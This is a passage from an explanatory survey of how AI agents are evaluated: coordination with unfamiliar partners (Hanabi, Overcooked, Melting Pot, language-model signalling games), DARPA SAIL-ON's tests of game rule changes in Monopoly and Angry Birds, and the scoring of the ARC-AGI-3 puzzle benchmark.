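However, some private codes survive too. If every colour hint means "play your fifth card", shuffling the colours makes no difference. One of the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play had learned this code, and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group. Other-Play also needs someone to specify the symmetries, which are easy to see in Hanabi but computationally hard to discover in general. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this requirement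 by training agents at successive levels, each of which learns to play well with the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at once.

Cross-play scores in Hanabi have since improved considerably, and the best methods now score above 24. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that cross-play is greatly affected by one existing setting, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Raising it well above the usual values set a new record for cross-play in Hanabi between agents that differ only in their random seed.

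Agents trained by the same method with different random seeds are still fairly similar, since they share a program as well as a learning rule. Wolski and colleagues therefore varied details that separate teams might program differently, such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers. In a cooperative game called Yokai, Other-Play agents scored an average of 4.85 with partners from a different version of the program and 4.89 with partners from their own. Varying only the seed may therefore be enough to test how agents play with unfamiliar partners. However, this was one method in one game, and they first discarded 11 of the 22 versions because they played poorly even with themselves.

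Playing with people is a much harder test. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, each of whom played one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85%. Other-Play did better on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks and tied on two. The self-play agent had scored a respectable 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

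### Unit tests for a cooking partner

Researchers study cooperation using a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The cooks often get in each other's way.

The method that exposed KataGo's weaknesses doesn't transfer easily to this game, because an adversary playing the other cook could stand in front of the delivery counter and stop any partner from scoring. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) instead borrowed the unit test from software engineering, where a programmer writes an unusual input and the correct output. They had tried games with real people, but human behaviour varied so much that they would have needed huge samples to learn anything.

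They began by listing awkward situations, and added more after watching trained agents and playing with them. They then turned each situation into concrete starting positions in which the right action would be obvious to a person. Their tests fall into three groups:

- **Unusual states.** The counters are cluttered, for example, or the agent is holding an object it doesn't need. The right response does not depend on who the partner is.
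- **Unusual partners.** The partner might insist on delivering a soup while the agent blocks the way, in which case the agent should move.
- **Partners the agent must identify from their past behaviour.** The partner may have stopped moving or be acting at random, so the agent should take over its work.

Each test has several variants, because small changes in position can alter what a learned agent does. The score is the share of successes over 50 runs. To check the tests, the researchers ran a hand-designed planning agent, which scored 86%, 95% and 75% on the three groups. The third group was meant to require memory, but this agent has essentially none, so some of those tests evidently don't require it. None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

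Knott and colleagues compared these results with the agents' average reward when paired with 20 partners they had not trained with. Ten of the partners were networks that imitated recorded human games, and ten were planning agents deliberately given human-like flaws.

"Diverse starts", a technique that begins training games from positions in recorded human play, generally raised the test scores. But average reward stayed the same with one kind of training partner and fell with the other. A developer who looked only at reward would have dropped a technique that made the agent better at handling odd situations.

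Training with a mixture of imitators and planners, rather than imitators alone, raised average reward significantly but left the test scores about the same. The average probably rose mostly because the 20 evaluation partners were the same kind of mixture, so they were more like the partners used in training. Almost all of the gain also came from a single kitchen.

The measures did agree in some comparisons. Training with 20 imitators instead of one improved both, perhaps because it made the agents better cooks in general. The tests have limits. Knott and colleagues left out situations with more than one reasonable response, though real partners often create them. They also wrote the tests themselves while watching the agents, whereas some later evaluations use tests that outside teams write and developers can't see.

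### Scoring agents among strangers in Melting Pot

Writing tests by hand takes a lot of work, so Melting Pot, a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind, uses trained agents to create unfamiliar situations. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) calls the map and rules of a game its "substrate". Developers can train on the substrate as much as they like. For the test, the evaluators add a "background population" of bots that the agents have never met. One bot, for example, helps to clean a shared river only if others are cleaning. The original release combined 21 substrates with various bots to make about 85 test scenarios.

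The score is the average reward of the agents under test, leaving out the bots' rewards. To compare games with different point systems, the researchers rescale it:

score = (agent's reward − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

On each scenario, a score of zero is the lowest reward any tested agent earned, and a score of one is the highest. The lowest often comes from an agent that moves at random, and the highest from an "exploiter" trained directly on the test. A score of one may therefore be far from the best possible result.

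In "visitor" scenarios the bots are in the majority, so the agents have to fit in with existing habits. In "resident" scenarios the agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few outsiders. A "universalization" scenario fills every place with copies of one agent. In a chemistry game, agents trained by one method did well in self-play and with the bots but poorly in the universalization scenario. Some had specialised in one part of the job and relied on others to do the rest.

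Leibo and colleagues also trained "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards equally during training. In two games that reward coordination, prosocial versions of two algorithms matched the ordinary versions in self-play but scored closer to random play in the tests. The prosocial agents had met only cooperators in training, so uncooperative bots could exploit them. In Melting Pot's own cooking games, however, no agent beat random play even in self-play. Poor scores with strangers in those games can't be attributed to unfamiliarity, because the agents had not learned to cook.

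### Language models with new partners

Language models have all learned from human writing, so they might be able to draw on the same customs and coordinate better than Hanabi agents. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a very small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal at no loss of points by turning on a light or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game for a point or less.

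Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. Suppose Bob always guesses, and reads the light as Alice intended with probability p. Signalling then earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. With no agreed code, p is about one half, so signalling earns about zero on average.

The models were told to aim for high scores with independent partners, but they scored well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code had any inherent advantage, then settled on "light on" for a cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "light on" for a dog as the natural convention. Gemini 3 Pro used its code consistently, so it did well when paired with itself.

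Other models could not even rely on that. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5% of games instead of about 75%. It usually turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it had seen.

Stronger models weren't reliably better. Two fairly small ones, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall almost every time, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. But the small models removed it less often when the researchers merely renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", which suggests that they didn't firmly grasp the problem. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

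Shared customs do sometimes help. In another small game, models that wrote programs to play it independently matched the options in alphabetical order and earned nearly the full reward, while traditional methods get a safer, lower one. But this approach is fragile because alphabetical order depends on the language. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the order is reversed in German, where the words are "Katze" and "Hund".

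Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a short written principle telling them to avoid any signalling code that they could swap for an equivalent one. This principle, which is close to a verbal statement of Other-Play, led the models to remove the wall consistently. But in a ten-round version of the game, where partners could have worked out a code early on, it made them keep choosing the safe but less rewarding option. The principle also helps only if separate developers agree to use it.

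Results in larger tasks are mixed. In an evaluation of full Hanabi that Hayler and colleagues cite, stronger language models do better in cross-play. The best models average about 15 points, even with software that makes deductions for them, while experienced people score over 20. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tests whether one model can recover a word from another's text, reports success rates of 53% to 83% for mixed pairs. Its table lists same-model pairs at 100%, but that figure is true by construction, so the difference does not measure the gap between self-play and cross-play.

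### Can test partners stand in for people?

Games with people are slow, and their results are noisy. The standard error in the board game club experiment was about 1.2 points after 20 games per agent. At that rate, reducing it to 0.17 would take about 1,000 games per agent. Programs that imitate people can play that many games cheaply, and every developer can test agents with the same partners.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built such partners for Hanabi from 147,621 games on hanab.live. They first trained networks to predict the human players' moves. These networks lost all their lives in 71% of three-player games with their own copies, because one mistake led to positions that were rare in the data. The researchers then trained them further through self-play, with a penalty for straying from the imitated moves, and the failure rate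 fell to 0.27%. They keep the partners on their own server and allow each registered entry 1,000 games, so that developers can't train against them.

In two-player games, the finished partners averaged 22.76 with each other. The best entry used *Off-Belief Learning*, a method that trains agents to start from the literal meaning of hints, and scored 21.04 without any human data. Other-Play had a median of 19 but averaged 13.91, because it either cooperated well or lost all three lives, which the challenge scores as zero. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored 5.43, or 9.91 when given a written description of the website's conventions, although it played only 100 games.

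Scores like these depend heavily on the partner. In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with copies of themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates people.

It also matters whose games are in the data. All the games from hanab.live follow a family of strategies called the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players mix these strategies in many ways, but a member of a board game club may know none of them. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two AI agents did better than human experts in live games with a varied group of strangers. The agents tended to do better than the experts when paired with non-experts, but the experts had a clear lead when paired with other experts. Each group had few games, but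 the pattern suggests that a test using only expert-like partners could rank the experts above the agents.

More seriously, imitators are least reliable in unusual situations, where there is little human data to copy. In Overcooked, they passed only 21% of the tests of unusual states, even though Knott and colleagues chose states where the right action would be obvious to a person. Self-play can make an imitator more competent in these situations, but it can't show what a person would have done. Dizdarević and colleagues found that their partners still predicted human moves about as well as before, with 63% accuracy in two-player games. But they tested this on ordinary games between people, not games with a strange AI partner, and they say the ultimate validation requires live play.

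For now, tests with fixed partners are more useful for rejecting agents than for approving them. An agent that fails with several competent, human-like partners will probably fail with many people too. A good score is weaker evidence, partly because the mix of partners can change after release. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. Hayler and colleagues point to a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. That caution works well with assertive human drivers, but two cautious cars can get stuck.

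## Changing the rules in the middle of a game

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, tested how AI agents respond when a familiar game changes. An agent played a game such as Monopoly many times in a row. Partway through the series, the evaluators changed something without warning, for example by adding a third die. The agent then had a limited number of games to recover.

### Keeping the tests from the designers

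In earlier research, the people who designed an agent often wrote its tests too. Holder, Langley and colleagues argue in *Introduction to open-world AI* (2025) that such tests misrepresent how well agents handle the unexpected. A designer who knows that a third die will be added to a game can prepare the agent for it. SAIL-ON therefore put a "firewall" between the ten teams that designed agents and the six that evaluated them. The evaluators wrote software that generated changes to each game and showed the designers only a few examples.

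Each agent also had to work in several domains, so a team could not succeed by anticipating every possible change in one game. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, a version of Minecraft, the shooting game VizDoom, and CartPole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole balanced, as well as tasks that involved recognising images or activities. By the end, every agent had to handle all the programme's types of change in three domains, plus one with military relevance.

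*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the procedure for Monopoly. In a trial of 40 games, the evaluators might introduce a change at game 10, so the agent plays nine ordinary games and then 31 changed ones. The starting point varies, and the agent doesn't know when the change will come. The agent can learn as it plays, but it can't stop to retrain, and the evaluators reset it before the next trial. Because luck matters so much in Monopoly, they run several trials for each change. They compare the agent with a baseline agent that has no special means of handling novelty.

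The agents could already play the ordinary game competently, so this test differs from putting an agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions. Researchers have since studied changed environments for software agents too, as in *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026).

### Eight types of change

SAIL-ON sorted changes into eight types, according to which part of the world they affect. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess:

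| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | things that do not act by themselves | the board has more columns |
| Agents | other players | the opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | how other players behave | the opponent takes more time over each move |
| Relations | fixed relationships between things | rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | what happens when things affect each other | a piece that captures another also leaves the board |
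| Environment | conditions that don't depend on any particular thing | all pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | what other players are trying to achieve | a player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| Events | sequences of changes that no player directly causes | captured pieces return after a delay |

Under this scheme, the ring attack on KataGo probably counts as a change in agents, because the opponent plays in a new way while the rules of Go stay the same.

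The type of a change is a poor predictor of how much it matters. A chess program may be unaffected by an opponent who takes longer over each move, but could lose to one who uses a new opening. To see what a change does, you have to follow its effects through the game.

### Recolouring the Monopoly board

In Monopoly, four players roll two dice to move around a board of 40 spaces. They buy properties and charge rent to anyone who lands on them, and the last player who isn't bankrupt wins. The properties belong to eight colour groups. A player who owns a whole group can build houses and hotels on it, which raises the rent steeply. Good players try to complete a group, often through trades, and then build on it.

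In one change that Kejriwal and Thomas describe, every coloured property turns green except the two most expensive, Park Place and Boardwalk, which stay blue, so the other 20 form a single group. In the ordinary game, an agent that owns two of the three orange properties could trade for the third and start building. On the new board, the same trade would give it three of the 20 green properties, and with four players buying, it would almost certainly never get the rest. The usual strategy of completing a cheap or mid-priced group no longer works.

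The blue pair is now the only colour group that anyone can realistically complete, so an agent should be willing to pay far more than usual for those two properties. Owning both lets it charge the only very high rents on the board. The four railroads also become much more valuable, because their rent rises with the number a player owns, regardless of colour.

Kejriwal and Thomas tested this change on agents that couldn't adapt. In most games, two different players bought the blue properties. Each tried to get the other's, but neither would give up its own. Nobody could build, and players collect $200 each time round the board, so the game tended to go on forever.

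Other recolourings have different effects. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, it becomes a group of one, and its owner can build on it immediately. An agent that doesn't notice misses the chance to build early but can otherwise play as before. If Park Place and Boardwalk both turn lime green, they still form a pair, so nothing important changes.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes by their effect on the best solution. Barriers make it longer, shortcuts make it shorter, and deltas leave its length the same. For example, if an agent has to unlock a door with a yellow key, requiring two keys is a barrier and leaving the door unlocked is a shortcut. Requiring a blue key instead may be a delta. An agent that keeps trying the yellow key will then never get through, even though the task is no harder for an agent that understands the change.

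### Measuring detection

SAIL-ON agents had to report when they thought the game had changed. Pinto, Renz and colleagues show in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* that it can be badly misleading to grade these reports by accuracy, the share of games that the agent correctly labels as ordinary or changed. Their Angry Birds trials had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones. With 15 ordinary levels, an agent that reported a change from the first level would be right 87% of the time without detecting anything.

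The same problem appears in their results for two real agents, A and B. With one change, Agent A had an accuracy of 16% and did not correctly detect the change in any trial. With another change, Agent B had an accuracy of 14%, but it detected the change in 54% of trials and never raised a false alarm. Its accuracy was low because it took about 53 levels to notice the change.

The programme instead used three measures:

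- **Correctly detected trials:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it has happened and not before.
- **False alarms:** the share of trials in which the agent reports a change before there is one.
- **Delay:** the number of changed games that pass before the agent reports the change, averaged over correctly detected trials.

Even the first measure is easy to inflate. In a 40-game trial with a change at game 10, an agent that raised the alarm at a randomly chosen game would be correct 31 times in 40 (78%). *OpenMIND*, a presentation by Musliner, Pelican and colleagues on one of the design teams, reports a real case of this. When the team removed a partly random detector from its Angry Birds agent, both false alarms and correctly detected trials fell. Including enough trials with no change helps expose this kind of guessing.

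False alarms can also do serious harm outside a game. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) discusses an underwater robot whose software came from a simple simulation. In the open sea, noisy sensor readings kept conflicting with the software's predictions. Such a robot can get stuck making new plans, drift off course and lose contact with its operators. Its developers had to simplify the sensor data before the robot could operate successfully.

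### Measuring reaction

Detecting a change is useful only if the agent can still do its task. SAIL-ON measured this in two main ways. Novelty reaction performance compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

novelty reaction performance = agent after / baseline before

Task improvement compares the two agents after the change:

task improvement = agent after / (agent after + baseline after)

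Suppose a baseline agent wins 70% of ordinary games but 14% once the rules change, while the agent under test wins 49% of games with the changed rules. The tested agent's novelty reaction performance is 49/70 = 0.70, so it wins 70% as often as the baseline did in the ordinary game. Its task improvement is 49/(49 + 14), or about 0.78. A task improvement of 0.5 would mean the two agents did equally well after the change.

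The evaluators calculated both measures over all the changed games and over the first 10%, when the agent had had little time to learn. They also calculated task improvement over the last 10%, when a slow learner should have caught up.

Both measures are necessary because some changes make a game harder for everyone, so an agent that reacts well can still score low on novelty reaction performance. Pinto and colleagues used an earlier version of that measure, in which 0.5 means that the agent does as well as the baseline did before the change. After one change that made Angry Birds much harder, Agent B scored only 0.12. But its task improvement over the last ten levels was 0.74, which means it earned roughly three times as many points as the baseline.

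Task improvement has its own weakness. If the baseline never wins after the change, an agent that wins 1% of its games gets a perfect score of 1. An agent can also beat the baseline because it was a better player to begin with. Pinto and colleagues therefore add a measure of whether the agent improves during the changed part of the trial:

improvement over time = final score / (initial score + final score)

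Here 0.5 means no improvement. An agent with this score may have adjusted immediately, adjusted not at all, or never needed to adjust.

### A Monopoly agent that reads the board

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the programme's best Monopoly agents. The agent looks only one move ahead. It discards any move that risks bankruptcy and estimates how good its position would be after each of the others. The estimate adds up the value of the agent's unmortgaged properties, the rent it expects to gain or lose over the next five turns, the same over five laps of the board, and the potential rent from completing a colour group.

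The agent takes the rents, the sizes of the colour groups and the dice probabilities from the current game where it can see them and otherwise infers them, instead of treating them as fixed. For example, it estimates how often each number comes up on each die and updates the estimate with every roll. If a landlord's rent doubles, the agent changes its estimate and plays accordingly.

The evaluators tested it in trials of 100 games against three simple agents. At that stage of the programme, they used three broader categories of change. Class changes introduced new kinds of object or action, attribute changes altered values such as rents or mortgage rates, and representation changes moved properties around the board or put them in different colour groups. The evaluators also labelled each change easy, medium or hard.

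| Change | Correctly detected trials | Games won | Games won by best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
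| Representation, medium | 32% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent won more games than the best rival did under eight of the nine kinds of change. It won more often with hard representation changes than in the ordinary game, although it correctly detected fewer than a third of them. This is probably because its estimate uses the current layout of the board, so the agent doesn't need to detect that the layout has changed.

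Hard class changes were the exception. The agent detected 48% of them, twice the best rival's rate, but won only 28.9% of its games. A formula that adds up rents and property values may not be able to account for a completely new kind of object or action, and detecting one isn't enough to work out how to respond to it.

These win rates also depend on weak opposition. When the evaluators put two copies of the agent in the same game, each won about 40% of the games.

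### Angry Birds with people for comparison

In Angry Birds, the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) designed one change for each of the eight types and applied each to five kinds of task, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. In all 40 combinations, the usual solution fails and the player can't succeed by avoiding the change.

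The study included 11 agents and 47 volunteers who were not experienced players. The table shows the share of levels that the volunteers and two versions of a deep Q-network passed towards the end of each trial. A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns to estimate how good each possible shot is. The fixed version stops learning after its initial training, while the adaptive version has an extra component designed to handle novelty.

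| Change | People | Fixed network | Adaptive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: a pig or block has a new colour | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| Agents: a fan blows objects sideways | 85% | 6% | 73% |
| Actions: an existing updraught gets stronger | 78% | 7% | 56% |
| Interactions: round wooden objects become magnetic | 69% | 10% | 75% |
| Relations: the slingshot is on the right | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Environment: gravity is upside down | 92% | 0% | 1% |
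| Goals: the updraught pushes down instead | 78% | 7% | 45% |
| Events: a storm starts after the first bird | 76% | 27% | 21% |

The adaptive network recovered well from several changes, but it failed completely when the slingshot was moved. It aimed using a trajectory calculator that the researchers supplied, which works only under the ordinary rules. The network could learn to choose different targets, but it couldn't correct the calculator, just as OpenAI Five couldn't improve its hand-written scripts. Upside-down gravity caused the same problem, and an agent that fired at random passed 3% of those levels, more than any other agent.

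With the magnetic objects, the adaptive network did slightly better than people. But the agents practised on 40 changed levels, while the volunteers had only four, and the volunteers' final scores cover just the last two. Gamage and colleagues found that no agent had matched the human level after the same number of attempts. People also have a lifetime of experience with fans and magnets, so the comparison doesn't measure only speed of learning.

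People noticed changes far better than the agents did, correctly detecting 96% of them, usually on the first changed level. The researchers told the learning agents when the change happened, so only the other agents had to detect it. The best of these, a planning program called Datalab, was correct in about 45% of trials and took around eight levels. A simpler program that always shoots directly at pigs took about five levels but was correct in 15% of trials. Its short delay is misleading because the measure excludes the changes it missed.

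### Coping without noticing

Holder and colleagues conclude that an agent's reaction did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately. The Monopoly results fit this conclusion, and the two agents that Pinto and colleagues tested are an even clearer case. When one change made Angry Birds much harder, Agent A correctly detected it in 84% of trials but scored nothing afterwards, evidently because it had no effective response.

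Agent B detected the same change in every trial, after an average of about eight levels. Its improvement over time was 0.50, which means its score didn't rise between the first ten changed levels and the last ten. The score should have risen if detection had triggered a better strategy, so Agent B probably had its advantage over the baseline before it detected the change.

People, too, sometimes cope with a change without noticing it. When a stronger updraught slightly altered the angle of a single shot, the volunteers' success did not depend on whether they had detected the change. They may have seen where the bird landed and adjusted their aim. In some other tasks, however, volunteers who took longer to notice a change also did worse.

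Some agents coped with a change without adapting to it. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) examines an agent that plays CartPole by simulating the result of each push. The agent performed just as well when gravity or the length of the pole changed, even though its simulations kept using the old values. Its predictions were wrong, but good enough for it to choose the right push. But a horizontal force that the agent had not allowed for lowered its performance, and a larger force lowered it more.

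Simple habits can have a similar effect. Musliner and colleagues gave their agent several general tactics, such as giving up on an action that keeps failing, or shooting at anything when there are no pigs in sight but the game isn't over. These often worked even though the agent had no explanation of what had changed. The team also thought that a little randomness in the agent's behaviour would have got it past some obstacles.

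In the last phase of the programme, agents also had to identify the type of change. Holder and colleagues report that this ability did not significantly help agents to adapt. That may be because the eight types are so broad. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new Monopoly rule that lets players stay in jail as long as they like, provided they pay a fee whenever they collect rent. Late in the game this could be very useful, because a player in jail can't land on anyone's hotel. But knowing that the change belongs to the "actions" type doesn't help an agent decide whether to stay, because for that it has to compare the fee with the rents it would avoid.

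Their own agent tries to learn such details. It uses the rules it knows to predict the board at its next turn, then checks for discrepancies. If an action fails although all its known conditions hold, or succeeds although one of them doesn't, the agent concludes that the rules for that action have changed and updates its model of them before planning again. The result is much more informative than a label, but the method requires a precise model of the ordinary rules.

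### Why difficulty is hard to predict

The evaluators' difficulty labels were poor predictors of the Monopoly agent's results. Its win rate rose from 75.0% to 81.6% as representation changes went from easy to hard, and it won far more games with medium attribute changes than with easy ones. The best rival's results were also out of order in all three categories. Some of this may be chance, since Gopalakrishnan and colleagues give no margins of error, but the results for hard class changes suggest a better explanation, which is that changes that are hard for one agent may be fairly easy for another. Hard class changes were difficult for both teams, but the agent that was stronger everywhere else did much worse on them.

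Doctor and colleagues distinguish the complexity of an environment from the difficulty of a particular change. Some aspects of complexity, such as the number of possible states, don't depend on the agent, but difficulty also depends on the agent's goals, skills and way of planning. Angry Birds with reversed gravity was easy for people and nearly impossible for every agent, while changing the strength of gravity in CartPole hardly mattered. By the end of SAIL-ON, evaluators still had no clear set of properties they could use to predict a task's difficulty.

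This makes it risky to compare scores from different evaluations. An agent that scores 0.8 on one hidden set of changes may be no better than one that scores 0.6 on another, because the second set may be harder. Agents that face the same set are easier to compare, but their ranking still depends on the mix of changes. If hard class changes had made up most of the Monopoly test, the best rival would probably have come out ahead.

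### The cost of secrecy

Holder and colleagues consider hidden tests essential, but acknowledge that hiding them makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify. A reviewer who reads that an agent won 81.6% of its games after a hard change can't check what the change was, whether it was hard, or whether the simulator applied it correctly.

Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from failures. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not say which class changes had beaten their agent, because the evaluators hadn't told them. Musliner and colleagues list "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among their lessons. When the simulator did something strange, a design team might be seeing either a deliberate change or a programming error.

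Even with the firewall, the designers could partly anticipate the changes. They knew the ordinary games, had seen examples of changes, and knew that a trial contained at most one change, which would last until the end. An agent in the real world doesn't have that information. According to Kejriwal and Thomas, the evaluators also trusted the designers not to have their agents detect changes from incidental clues in the software, such as an unfamiliar entry in the data the simulator sent them.

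The evaluators reduced these drawbacks by periodically releasing small sets of changes they had already used, while keeping the rest hidden. Designers could then study some of their agents' failures. The Monopoly simulator and a program that generates example changes are also public, so outsiders can run similar tests.

Evaluators could also make everything public from the start. *NovGrid* comes with 11 ready-made changes to a simple grid world, so anyone can repeat an experiment exactly. But designers can train their agents on all 11, and good results are then weak evidence that the agents can handle other changes. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by keeping a test hidden until the final evaluation and then publishing all of it. Reviewers could then check the results, but the evaluators would need to invent new changes for the next round.

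## Puzzle games with no instructions

SAIL-ON's agents already knew how to play Monopoly when the evaluators changed it. In ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, the agent has never seen the game before, and nobody tells it the rules or the goal.

François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, made the case for testing agents this way in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or build it in by hand. OpenAI Five got most of its skill at Dota from 45,000 years of practice. Programmers could in principle have written a strong Dota player themselves, and its skill would have come from their knowledge of the game. Neither program would be much use at a different game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the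 efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems become equally good at the same tasks, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less experience is more intelligent.

A test of this ability has to prevent developers from getting a good score by training a system on similar tasks or building in specialised knowledge. Chollet therefore uses tasks that nobody has seen and that require only knowledge almost everyone has, such as that objects still exist when something covers them, or that a closed shape has an inside. Each puzzle in his first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

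Not everyone accepts the definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle. That worry matters to anyone who wants to know how an agent will cope with new situations, however "intelligence" is defined.

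### How the games work

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Suppose one key moves a small square, which stops when it reaches a dark line. The player might guess that dark lines are walls, then notice a shape in the corner that matches the square and try to reach it. If the level ends, the guess about the goal was right. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

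According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games different from existing video games and from each other. As a rough check, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

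The benchmark has 135 games. Only 25 are public, and they are easier and meant as a demonstration. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for a prize competition, and very few people have access to them. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so developers can't prepare for them in detail by studying the public games.

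ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. It prompted them to finish after 20 minutes, but the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of its ten testers finished it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this condition, not that a typical person can finish all of them.

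### Counting actions

An agent that tries everything will eventually finish many levels, so ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions it needs. Only actions that affect the game count, and the agent can think for as long as it likes. The original score for a completed level, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it, was

level score = (human actions / agent actions)², with a maximum of 1

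If the human baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)² = 25%, and an agent that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)² = 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

The April 2026 revision of the paper has more lenient rules. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten first-time players. It is now the upper median of those who completed the level, for example the third-best of five. An agent that beats the baseline can also earn up to 115% for a level. (The paper's equation applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%, and so does *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for these games.)

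Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. Playing those levels faster wouldn't raise its score, because the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The extra 15% can make up for slow play on another level but not for failing one. To save money, ARC Prize also stops an agent once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, so the agent that needs 100 actions would usually score nothing.

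A score of 100% is a demanding standard, since many of the human testers didn't finish their games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Alberto's blog post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts human scores reliably above 90%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate at least comes from recorded games.

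### From half a percent to 99.9%

Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out. Under the revised rules, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and overtook Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rose from 0.37% to 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, a drop that can't be due to more lenient rules alone.

The order hardly matters with scores this low. If a game has six levels, the tutorial carries 1/21 of the weight, so an agent that completed only the tutorial, at human speed, in six of the 55 semi-private games would score about 0.5%. A small neural network won a preview competition in 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned which actions change the picture and then explored widely. The games were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the language models were not even exploring well.

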